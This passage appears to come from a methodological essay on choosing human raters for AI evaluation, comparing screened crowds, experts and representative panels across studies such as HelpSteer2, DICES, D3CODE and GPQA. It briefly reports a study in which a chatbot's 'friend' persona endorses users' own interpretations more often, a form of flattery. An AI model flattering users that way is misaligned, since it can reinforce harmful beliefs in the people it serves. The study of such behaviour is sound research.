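Entry tests can greatly increase agreement. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate article summaries. The workers studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary came from the article. Only 26 passed, which required matching the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. They could then do about an hour of further rating, and 12 completed it. The procedure cost $514, or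 about $43 for each of the 12 workers who qualified.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a new task, scoring how far the information in one summary overlapped with that in another. Eight finished it within a week, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53. Among 276 workers who hadn't taken the entry test, alpha was 0.08, barely better than chance. Pooling these unscreened workers into groups of five and using each group's median score raised alpha only to 0.19.

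The platform's reputation scores were a poor substitute for a test. All 200 applicants had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, but 62 failed an attention check, which was a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers. Excluding those 62 raised the average alpha on the entry test from 0.25 to 0.41.

An attention check catches people who aren't reading. Evaluators also need control items with substantive answers to catch people who read carefully but don't know enough, and somebody has to know those answers. Evaluators need to keep checking workers after hiring them, too. One of Zhang's 12 qualified workers submitted most of the hour-long task faster than a person could normally read the articles. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

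The design of the task matters too. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) asked workers to rate 14 Wikipedia articles on a 7-point scale and compared the results with ratings by Wikipedia administrators. In the first version, workers rated several qualities and suggested improvements. Nearly half of the suggestions (48.6%) were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article, and 30.5% of the ratings took less than a minute. Eight people produced 73% of the suspicious responses.

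In the second version, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords summarising it. These answers were easy to check, and faking them took about as much effort as reading the article. In this version, 2.5% of responses contained a meaningless, incorrect or copied summary, and 6.5% took under a minute. The median time rose from 90 seconds to just over four minutes.

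The correlation with the administrators' ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but this is much weaker evidence. With only 14 articles, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.88, so the increase could easily be chance. The administrators were also experts in Wikipedia's standards rather than in the subjects of the articles, which included Hinduism and Germany. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checkable questions make people read, but only weak evidence that they improve people's judgment.

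Kittur's experiment also offers some evidence about pay, though it wasn't designed to. Kittur and colleagues paid workers 5 cents per article in both versions and changed only the rating task. At the median times, the hourly rate fell from about $2.00 to $0.73, while the quality of the work improved. This suggests that paying more for a badly designed task may be a poor way to improve the work. Pay may still matter, and evaluators shouldn't want to defend either rate.

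The evidence on training is thinner. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a collection of rated AI answers, contractors hired through Scale AI took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. No comparison group skipped the course. Zhang's workers also got their instructions and test together. In both cases, the training may have improved the raters, or the test may just have removed the bad ones.

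### Agreement after filtering

The successor to that dataset shows how much agreement a determined evaluator can produce, and why the agreement figure needs careful interpretation. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected ratings to train reward models, which predict how people would score an answer. Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States, who scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

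Agreement on helpfulness started at a weighted kappa of 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified how the instructions applied to awkward cases, such as whether a coherent answer had to fit the earlier conversation. At least two human reviewers checked each rating, and Scale AI removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The project kept only the three ratings of each answer that were closest together. After these steps, kappa was 0.706. NVIDIA then discarded answers whose remaining helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, along with the other answer to the same prompt, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, the filters removed about half of the ratings.

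Some of this increase would have happened even if no rater had improved. Suppose the first three raters score an answer 0, 2 and 4, and the project adds two more, who score it 1 and 3. The five scores cover every point on the scale, but the three closest could be 1, 2 and 3, which are close enough to pass the final filter. A reader of the finished dataset would see three raters in moderate agreement.

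Because NVIDIA made several changes at once, the published figures don't show how much of the first increase came from clearer instructions and how much from dropping ratings. The final increase came entirely from dropping disputed material.

The ratings proved useful in an outside test. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on different sets of human ratings and measured how often it preferred the better of two answers on RewardBench, a public benchmark. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had only one rater per answer. However, HelpSteer2 also contained answers from stronger models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the new rating process. NVIDIA researchers also later criticised RewardBench itself, partly because it used GPT-4's judgments to set some of its correct answers.

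Discarding disputed items is reasonable when the aim is clean training data, but it would be a serious mistake when certifying safety. Suppose an evaluator collects ratings of 1,000 chatbot answers, drops the 100 on which raters disagreed and finds that 96% of the remaining 900 are safe. If half of the dropped answers were unsafe, the chatbot's real score is 91.4%. As the HealthBench physicians showed, disputed answers are often the borderline ones, and an evaluator certifying safety should be especially careful with those.

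HelpSteer2's raters also lacked the expertise to judge programming code, so NVIDIA filtered out prompts that contained it, along with prompts in languages other than English. For the next dataset, it recruited people who could handle both. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report that more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers. Raters of science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them.

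After filtering, kappa was 0.896 for the general pool, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the multilingual pool. These figures can't show whether the degrees helped, because the pools rated different material and NVIDIA had again kept only the three closest judgements per item. The decision to set entry requirements is more informative, because it shows that a company with a lot of experience in controlling the quality of general raters still thought it needed specialists for specialist work.

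The judgements also differed by vendor. Raters from Scale AI, who handled everything except the multilingual material, tended to call one answer clearly better, while raters from the translation company Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters to judge more or less strongly, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. If training is the explanation, how a vendor trains its raters can affect ratings as much as the raters' backgrounds do.

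### Crowds judging AI answers

The most direct recent evidence on crowds and AI-written text comes from *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025). In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and writes an answer based on them. The researchers collected six answers to each of 65 questions, three by paid human writers and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 420 native English speakers on Prolific to compare the answers in pairs. Five people judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven criteria, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more of the topic. The resulting collection, CrowdRAG-25, contains 47,320 judgements.

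Alpha averaged only 0.19 at first. Gienapp and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and removed roughly the weakest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. They also excluded the pairs on which the crowd had mostly failed to reach a majority, about a fifth of the total, which raised it further to 0.48.

The researchers also tried showing workers one answer at a time, with a four-point scale for each quality. After the same correction for competence, alpha was 0.21, about half the figure for pairs. The single-answer trial covered only 47 answers, but the result fits what Karpinska and colleagues saw when they put human and GPT-2 stories side by side. People seem to find it much easier to say which of two texts is better than to score single texts consistently.

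This is a strong argument for ranking models by pairwise comparison. Certifying a system is harder, because the evaluator has to determine whether it is good enough, and the better of two answers may still be dangerous. The evaluator could include a reference answer that just meets the standard and ask raters whether the system's answer is better or worse. But somebody has to decide what just meets the standard, and for a medical chatbot that person probably needs to be a physician.

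The correction for competence also has a weakness. Snow and colleagues judged their workers against expert labels. The model used for CrowdRAG-25 had no such labels, so it inferred competence from the pattern of the workers' own judgements. That works well if most workers are usually correct and only a minority are careless, but if most workers share a mistake, the model may rate the few who are right as incompetent.

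Gienapp and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by having three experts from their own team judge 30 pairs, and found no evidence of it. But they had picked pairs that the crowd found hard to decide, and the experts barely agreed with one another either, with an average alpha of 0.03. This supports the idea that some pairs are too close to call, but it doesn't show that the crowd was right about the other pairs, which the experts didn't judge.

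The crowd also never had to judge factual correctness, which Gienapp and colleagues left out because it would have required comparing each answer in detail with its sources. One of the seven questions concerned "topical correctness", but it asked only which text better answered the query. The workers preferred GPT-4o's answers overall. Those answers may have been better, but an answer that misreported its sources in clear, well-organised prose could also have won. CrowdRAG-25 is therefore fairly good evidence that a managed crowd can compare AI answers consistently for clarity and coverage, but it hardly tests the experts' main argument, which is about errors that laypeople can't see on the page.

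### A crowd that agrees with itself

Zhang and colleagues compared their screened workers with experts on 50 questions from the summary-overlap task. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement, so the comparison doesn't show whether the workers, who agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.53, were right.

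Zhang and colleagues recruited a second crowd of eight workers through CloudResearch, a service that vets crowdworkers. Their scores correlated significantly with the first group's, but their correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.08, with a similarly wide interval. Two crowds that agree might both be correct, or might both be reading the task in a way the experts didn't intend. The experts' scores don't seem to have been just noise, since GPT-4's scores correlated with them at 0.83.

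This is awkward for the crowd view because the screening was good by ordinary standards. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' answers almost perfectly. But that test covered three summaries, and the later task used a different question and scale. Workers who pass a test on one task may not do well on another, even when both involve summaries.

Strict screening also reduces the crowd to a small panel. Of the 200 people who started in Zhang's study, eight were left to do the final ratings. A group that small loses much of the variety that might have made the raters' errors cancel. A larger panel is possible, but at a 6% pass rate an evaluator would need nearly 1,700 applicants to find 100 qualified raters, and only two-thirds of Zhang's qualified workers finished the next job.

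Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a test of correctness to the later stage of screening. An evaluator could also mix expert-labelled items into the real work, as Snow's weighting method requires. Both approaches need experts to write the answer key. A crowd can do most of the experts' work on tasks that laypeople can learn, but the evaluator still needs experts to find out which tasks those are.

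## The case for raters who resemble the people affected

Supporters of the third view argue that the correct rating for offence, tone, usefulness and much of what companies call safety is the reaction of the people the system affects, so experts have no answer key. On this view, a panel is valid if it reacts as those people would, and raters' degrees matter only if they change that reaction.

On this view, rating is more like an opinion poll than an exam. In the conversations Katya scored, people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. Suppose that such learners make up 80% of a chatbot's users and find 14% of its corrections humiliating, while native speakers make up the other 20% and find 4% humiliating. The rate across all users is then 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 4% = 12%. A panel of American graduates who all grew up speaking English would report 4%, and the certificate would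 show that raters found 96% of corrections acceptable. An offshore rater in Hanoi would resemble most of these users much more closely than the American graduates do.

Pollsters correct unbalanced samples by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, and evaluators can do the same if their panel includes some people from those groups. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few of them. If learners should account for 80% of the result but only five of 100 raters are learners, each of those five determines 16% of it.

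Existing collections of ratings seem to be unbalanced. PRISM, a collection of people's preferences between AI answers, covers 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain and that highly educated people are overrepresented. Whether this distorts the results depends on how differently other people would have rated the answers.

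### Safety ratings and raters' backgrounds

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more safety ratings per conversation than the three to five that most projects collect. The conversations ran up to five turns, and in them people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of the Americans for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

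*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates how background affected the safety ratings of 252 raters in this project. With other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either sex. Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Its results section says that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while its discussion says that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

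These estimates show that background can matter, but not that it predicts an individual's ratings well. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation explained by its fixed factors only from 28.1% to 29.7%, and those factors included which batch of conversations a person had rated. Some groups were also very small. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating from an Indigenous rater rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for white raters. But only ten raters were Indigenous, so a few unusual people could have produced much of that difference.

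Recruiting a mixed panel also doesn't guarantee that every group affects the result. Of the 104 American raters, 23 were Black. If all 23 had called a conversation unsafe and everyone else had called it safe, a majority vote would have rated it safe with 78% of the vote. Reporting only the majority verdict therefore loses much of the benefit of recruiting a diverse panel.

Quality control can have the same effect. The DICES researchers treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one sign that a rater was unreliable. They inspected these raters' answers by hand before removing anyone, which was sensible because someone who keeps disagreeing may be careless or may be the only person on the panel who recognises a particular insult.

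### Offensiveness in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate English-language social media comments. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The researchers excluded anyone who failed any of five plainly inoffensive control items. The dataset has 4,554 comments, each rated by at least three people from each region.

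Agreement was very low within every region, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among each region's raters by their agreement with raters from other regions, so a ratio of 1 would mean that raters agreed no more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the "Sinosphere", the region that includes China. They had deliberately chosen many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about, so agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

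*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) gives effect sizes for what appears to be the same data collection, with 4,295 people. Average ratings ran from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale that evidently starts at zero. The 0.39-point gap is fairly small, at about 0.29 standard deviations. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but with this many raters even small differences will be statistically significant. Giving people a definition of offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

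Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, the rater's country for 2.9% and the region for 0.7%. Two people from the same country may therefore differ far more than two countries do, which weakens the case for representative panels when panels are small. Averaging the ratings of *n* people from one country reduces only the individual differences, which fall to 39.5/*n*, while country and region together still contribute 3.6, so the two are equal at about 11 raters. In a panel of three, which individuals the evaluator happened to hire matters much more than where they live, but in a panel of 100 from one country, the national leaning is the larger problem.

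This calculation covers only how strict people are in general. Raters from different regions may also disagree about particular comments. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found one comment about abortion, same-sex marriage and God's law offensive, while most in the other four regions didn't. But with as few as three raters per region, one person changing their mind could reverse a region's majority.

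Some of the apparent cultural difference may also come from how raters handled confusion. Raters could say that they didn't understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. All the raters had reported good English, and Americans are unlikely to understand American internet arguments less well than people elsewhere. Perhaps raters in some countries were more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead.

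Small differences on single questions can add up to large differences in outlook. Agarwal and colleagues used answers to a long international survey of values to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. Their predictions were right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So people from different countries may rate a single comment similarly even if their values differ widely overall.

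### Five raters per country

Recent work has moved from offensive comments to chatbot behaviour. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studied whether people in 12 countries agree on what counts as political bias, stereotyping, flattery of delusions and similar faults. In one test, a chatbot rejects *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness, and names medical causes, but agrees to help the user log the folk belief alongside the symptoms. Raters judged whether the chatbot was validating a delusion fully, partially or not at all.

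The researchers recruited 60 laypeople, five from each of 12 countries, and each person rated 31 short scenes. The scenes tested 11 underlying questions, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes an answer balanced. Only one of the 11 questions got the same majority verdict in every country. In the scenes about stereotypes, raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the rest.

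Whether five people can speak for a country depends on how well they agree with one another. Ayad and colleagues measured this with weighted kappa:

| Country | Kappa | Country | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.543 | Philippines | 0.301 |
| Egypt | 0.517 | Germany | 0.195 |
| Uganda | 0.388 | Canada | 0.166 |
| Pakistan | 0.367 | United Kingdom | 0.154 |
| United States | 0.359 | India | 0.132 |
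| Australia | 0.324 | France | 0.103 |

The overall agreement figure was 0.280. The five French raters, at 0.103, barely agreed more than chance would predict, and another five might easily have produced a different "French" verdict. Agreement was higher among the five Nigerian raters, which makes their majority verdict more stable but doesn't show that they were typical of Nigerians.

The countries are also hard to compare because their raters judged different texts. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write separate scenes for each country, along with a short justification for each possible answer. If the Pakistani scene contained a cruder stereotype than the French one, raters from anywhere might have marked it more strictly. Having all 60 people rate some of the same scenes would have separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the text.

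A representative panel can still give a misleading result if it judges unrepresentative material. The comments in D3CODE were all in English and came from existing collections, so they probably missed many insults that matter in Cairo or São Paulo. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot will treat Egyptians needs Egyptian raters and material drawn from situations in Egypt.

Agarwal and colleagues tried a different way to work with small samples. They asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two AI answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country, rather than which one they preferred. A secular Brazilian can answer this without sharing the views of religious Brazilians, so the panel doesn't have to be representative of the country. But the raters have to know their country well, and people recruited through an online platform may have a distorted idea of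 how their compatriots think. The method in effect treats raters as experts on their own society, so the evaluator has to check their expertise, perhaps against a national survey.

### People who used the chatbot and people who read the transcript

Even raters who match the people affected in age and nationality usually read conversations that somebody else had. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) tested whether this matters, using 1,920 conversations that people had held with four chatbots designed to be empathetic. Those people had already rated their conversations for qualities such as empathy, politeness and likability, and given an overall score. Svikhnushina and Pu then paid three Mechanical Turk workers per conversation to read the transcript and answer the same questions.

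The readers' scores correlated with the users' at only 0.32. The users also rated conversations about happy and unhappy events differently, but the readers' ratings showed no significant difference. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders can't properly capture what it was like to use the chatbot.

That may be right, but the readers were also very noisy. Their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.05 and 0.11. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

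reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three readers and an *r* of 0.11, this gives 0.27. Even if the readers understand the experience perfectly, their average can be expected to correlate with anything else at no more than the square root of 0.27, about 0.52. So a good part of the gap between 0.32 and 1 could come from having too few consistent readers, a problem that the crowd view's screening and extra raters might reduce.

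The readers did better at comparing chatbots than at judging individual conversations. Their average scores for the chatbots correlated with the users' at 0.97, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.61, which could be chance with so few chatbots. Readers could apparently tell much better chatbots from much worse ones, but may not have put similar ones in the right order.

The users in this experiment were also crowdworkers. The researchers gave each one an emotion and a situation to act out, so the experiment compares people playing a role with people reading the conversation. Someone who had actually lost a job that morning might differ from both groups. The study of empathic communication discussed earlier did include ratings from people who had sought support, and on most questions the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were.

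### When people like an answer that experts would flag

Most of the problems raised so far with using representative raters are practical, and larger panels and better material would reduce them. A different kind of problem arises when the people affected can't see what is wrong with an answer. The DICES project had in-house safety experts label the same 350 conversations that its American panel rated. The experts disagreed with the panel's majority on 34% of the conversations, calling 30% "unsafe" that the majority called "safe" and 4% "safe" that the majority called "unsafe".

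The panel did not necessarily miss these dangers. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, which counted a conversation as unsafe if the chatbot promoted a brand or took a political side, so they knew those rules better, and many users might not care about them. But the "unsafe" label also covered misinformation, which users can find hard to recognise. The label therefore combines questions about policy and facts, where experts have an advantage, with questions about bigotry, where the target of a remark may know more than the expert.

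Judgements of writing can split in a similar way. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers trained in master's programmes in creative writing imitate authors such as Han Kang and Jonathan Franzen, and compared their work with imitations by AI models, some only prompted and some given further training. Trained writers and lay readers judged the human and AI prose differently, though the main finding was that readers preferred the further-trained AI's output to the experts' work. Neither group is mistaken in answering differently, and which group to ask depends on the purpose. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should care most about the lay readers, while a teacher who wants to know whether a passage has caught Han Kang's style has more reason to ask the trained writers.

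Emotional support is a harder case, because an answer that people like could make them worse off. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges recorded whether the replies soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the writer's own interpretation. The judges' scores agreed fairly well with those of clinically trained raters.

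Chi and colleagues found that, on average, the friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist version endorsed less and offered more. The friend version agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version. For example, if someone wrote that their sister missed a birthday dinner because she despises them, both versions might say how painful that must have been. The friend might add that the sister clearly doesn't care, while the therapist might ask whether she could have had another reason.

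The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults on Prolific, who rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. The researchers treated these scores as equivalent. They also gave the raters a description of each behaviour and asked whether it was present. Where two clinically trained raters had both found a form of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). For soothing, the figure was 86%.

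This is decent evidence that helpfulness scores can hide a difference in what a chatbot does, but weaker evidence that laypeople can't learn to see it. Each lay rater saw replies to only one post, without the screening or practice that a well-run crowd project would provide. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The clinically trained raters, who came from a university counselling programme, also had trouble with endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing.

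The title claims more than the experiment shows, because the lay raters weren't users. They read replies to strangers' posts, much like the outside readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's experiment. The person who wrote about her sister might have noticed sooner that the chatbot had taken her side, or might have liked the reply even more because of that. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and agreeing with a user who really has been mistreated may be right.

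The evidence supports measuring whether users like a chatbot's replies separately from whether the replies are good for them, with different raters for each. Users should rate whether they like a reply, and the sample should preferably be people who brought their own problems to the chatbot, in proportions that match the whole user population. A clinician can't overrule a user who found a reply cold. Whether a reply is good for users depends on what happens afterwards, which they can't know when they rate it. Clinically trained raters are better placed to recognise a reply that might reinforce a harmful belief, but their rating is still a prediction, and testing it would require following users over time.

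The case for representative raters is strongest for offence, because feeling insulted is a large part of the harm. It is weakest for topics like drug interactions, where a patient may be pleased with advice that injures them. Many evaluations need both representative and expert panels, and averaging their scores would hide cases where users liked a reply that clinicians considered risky.

A chatbot can also affect people who don't use it. If it persuades a user to stop speaking to her sister, the sister is affected, as are members of a religious minority it stereotypes in conversations they never see. A representative sample of users could leave these people out, so an evaluator concerned about them would have to recruit them separately.

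## Does a degree in itself predict better ratings?

Most comparisons of experts with crowds don't separate the effect of education from the effects of practice and attention. Researchers can't take people with the same subject knowledge, training and motivation and give half of them a degree. The evidence on what a degree adds by itself therefore comes from studies that hold education constant and vary something else, and from statistical comparisons of graduates and non-graduates who did the same work.

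### Ten graduates, seven tasks

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten raters from an annotation company for seven labelling tasks. All ten had a bachelor's degree and at least two years of experience. They first tried about 50 items from each task, and the researchers answered their questions and clarified the guidelines. Each task had 1,500 items, and five of the ten raters then labelled each item without seeing one another's answers.

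How often the raters agreed depended heavily on the task. At least four of the five chose the same label for 89.9% of items when judging whether an image matched a search phrase, 86.1% when sorting bills by type, and only 44.8% when sorting long posts from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

Some of this agreement is due to chance, especially in tasks with few labels. In a task about medical privacy with only two labels, at least four raters agreed on 80.1% of items, but five people flipping coins would do so on 37.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was 0.39 for medical privacy and 0.84 for the bills, which had 31 possible labels. Agreement still varied widely between tasks after this correction, and the raters' education can't explain the variation because the same ten people did all the tasks.

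One of the bills came from a business called Leisure Tea House. Three raters filed it under food and dining, and two under culture and leisure. The guidelines put drinks in the first category and leisure venues in the second, so both answers are defensible. It's hard to see how a degree would help. (The raters' own degrees were in subjects such as law, e-commerce and land resource management.)

Ke and colleagues had no raters without degrees, so we can't tell whether non-graduates would have agreed less or just as much. But the study does show that reliability can be either good or fairly poor when all the raters are graduates.

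### Graduates and non-graduates in the same crowd

For a direct comparison, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people on Prolific, in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Different groups did different tasks. Three of the tasks produced scores that the researchers could compare by education, after allowing for the rater's age, gender and race and for the item. The table shows how far each group's scores differed from those of people who had stopped at high school:

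| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (accuracy, 0–1) | +0.027 | +0.060 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (1–5) | −0.015 | +0.052 |
| Politeness of work emails (1–5) | −0.145 | −0.135 |

Only the first task has right answers. People read a passage and highlighted the words that answered a question. Their F1 scores measured accuracy as how closely the highlighted words matched a reference answer. People with graduate degrees did better than those who had stopped at high school (p = 0.001). People with college degrees had a smaller advantage, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

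Education seems to predict slightly more accurate reading, but age predicted a larger difference. People aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than those aged 18 to 25, nearly twice the gap associated with a graduate degree. Pei and Jurgens suggest that people with graduate degrees more often have jobs that involve a lot of reading. If that explains the education gap, an evaluator might do just as well recruiting anyone who reads a lot at work. Also, in a check of 50 questions on which the crowd's answer had lost marks, the crowd had correctly answered eight for which the reference answer was wrong.

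Both groups of graduates rated the same emails as less polite than people without degrees did, but there is no answer key to show who was right. Pei and Jurgens treat such differences as valid differences in view. A panel of only graduates would give a politeness score about 0.14 points lower than a panel of only people without degrees. If most of a chatbot's users don't have degrees, the graduate panel's score would be the less valid one. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings.

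The p-values probably overstate the certainty of all these results. Each person rated 50 comments or emails, or answered ten questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The statistical model, as Pei and Jurgens describe it, accounted for differences between items but not for this similarity. The politeness gap is large enough that it may well remain significant in a model that accounts for both, but the reading advantage is less certain.

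Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) looked for a similar advantage in a task closer to applying a rubric. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowdworkers each classified 20 political texts, using written rules based on one of 14 published studies. The researchers, PhD students at Harvard, independently classified the same texts by the same rules.

The average worker agreed with the PhD students 65% of the time. Workers with at least a bachelor's degree agreed with them 5.1 percentage points more often than other workers did, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). But some tasks were much harder than others, and graduates may have happened to get the easier ones. When Nakamura and colleagues compared workers within the same task and allowed for political knowledge, news reading, related coursework and time spent, the advantage fell to 3.3 points and could easily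 have been chance (p = 0.38).

They conclude that there is little evidence that a rater's characteristics predict the quality of their work. That's a fair description of their results, but it doesn't rule out an effect of education. The uncertainty around the 3.3 points ranges from a disadvantage of about 4 points to an advantage of about 11. Adjusting for political knowledge may hide some of a degree's benefit, if university teaches people about politics and that knowledge helps them classify political texts. Graduates may also have agreed with the PhD students because both groups read the texts in a similar way, rather than because their answers were right.

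In one study, researchers randomly gave some workers the original rules and others a clearer version with examples. With the clearer rules, the workers' agreement with one another rose from an alpha of 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the PhD students rose from 60.3% to 65.8%, though with only 22 workers, that increase could be due to chance. The 5.5-point increase is about the same size as the unadjusted advantage of having a degree, and an evaluator can clarify the rules without excluding anyone.

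*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) collected quality ratings of charts and other data visualisations from 603 crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, with similar results. Raters with relevant jobs and more education were somewhat more consistent and closer to expert standards. But the differences were limited, and ratings from people with less education or no relevant profession were still reliable after quality checks and pooling. The raters with the advantage had both the education and the relevant jobs, so it may come more from their jobs.

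### Educated people outside their field

When a task requires specialised knowledge, a degree in something else helps very little. The best-known evidence is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after setting aside clear mistakes they later recognised. Highly educated people from other disciplines got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

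The gap would be smaller on most of the questions that people ask chatbots, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that web searches couldn't answer. Rating an answer is also different from answering a question, because a rater sees the chatbot's reasoning and may spot a contradiction in it without knowing the subject. Still, someone who can't work out the answer in half an hour has little to check the chatbot's conclusion against. A certificate for a scientific chatbot that mentioned only "PhD-level raters" would leave out the subjects of their PhDs, which are the most important fact about them.

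Even "chemist" may be too broad a description. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists each answered 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers they hadn't seen, and averaged 73.3%. One scored 94.1% on questions from his own area. He may just have been the strongest of the eight, but the group's answers also suggest that each chemist had different gaps in their knowledge.

At least five of the eight chemists chose the correct answer on 94% of the questions. If each had been right 73.3% of the time and they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 86%. Pooling their answers worked better than this predicts, as it would if the chemists had different specialties and the rest could usually outvote whoever didn't know the topic. In 77.5% of the cases where two or three of them got a question wrong, they didn't all pick the same wrong answer. An evaluator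 who needs expert raters may get more from specialists with different backgrounds than from specialists with the same background.

Raters also need to be given prompts in fields they know. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report, based on internal guidance, about contracted raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Google's guidelines had previously told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. The new guidelines reportedly told them not to skip such prompts but to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. Raters could now skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One rater objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to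 someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems are working. It added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only judging what they understood.

This is a reasonable defence if Google keeps the scores for different qualities separate and uses the notes. A lawyer can usefully judge whether an answer about chemotherapy is well organised. But suppose three well-educated raters honestly give the answer 5 out of 5 for clarity and note that they can't judge the medicine. If someone later averages the ratings into a single quality score and ignores the notes, a dangerous answer could get full marks. Requiring every rater to have a degree wouldn't prevent this, but sending medical prompts to people with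 medical training would.

### Claimed expertise

Evaluators who recruit through a crowd platform often have to rely on what raters say about themselves. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people read Reddit comments containing "they" and decide whether the word referred to several people, to anyone of a certain kind ("any expert worth *their* salt") or to one specific person. Each person judged 48 comments after reading a short explanation and trying ten examples:

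| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers claiming skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
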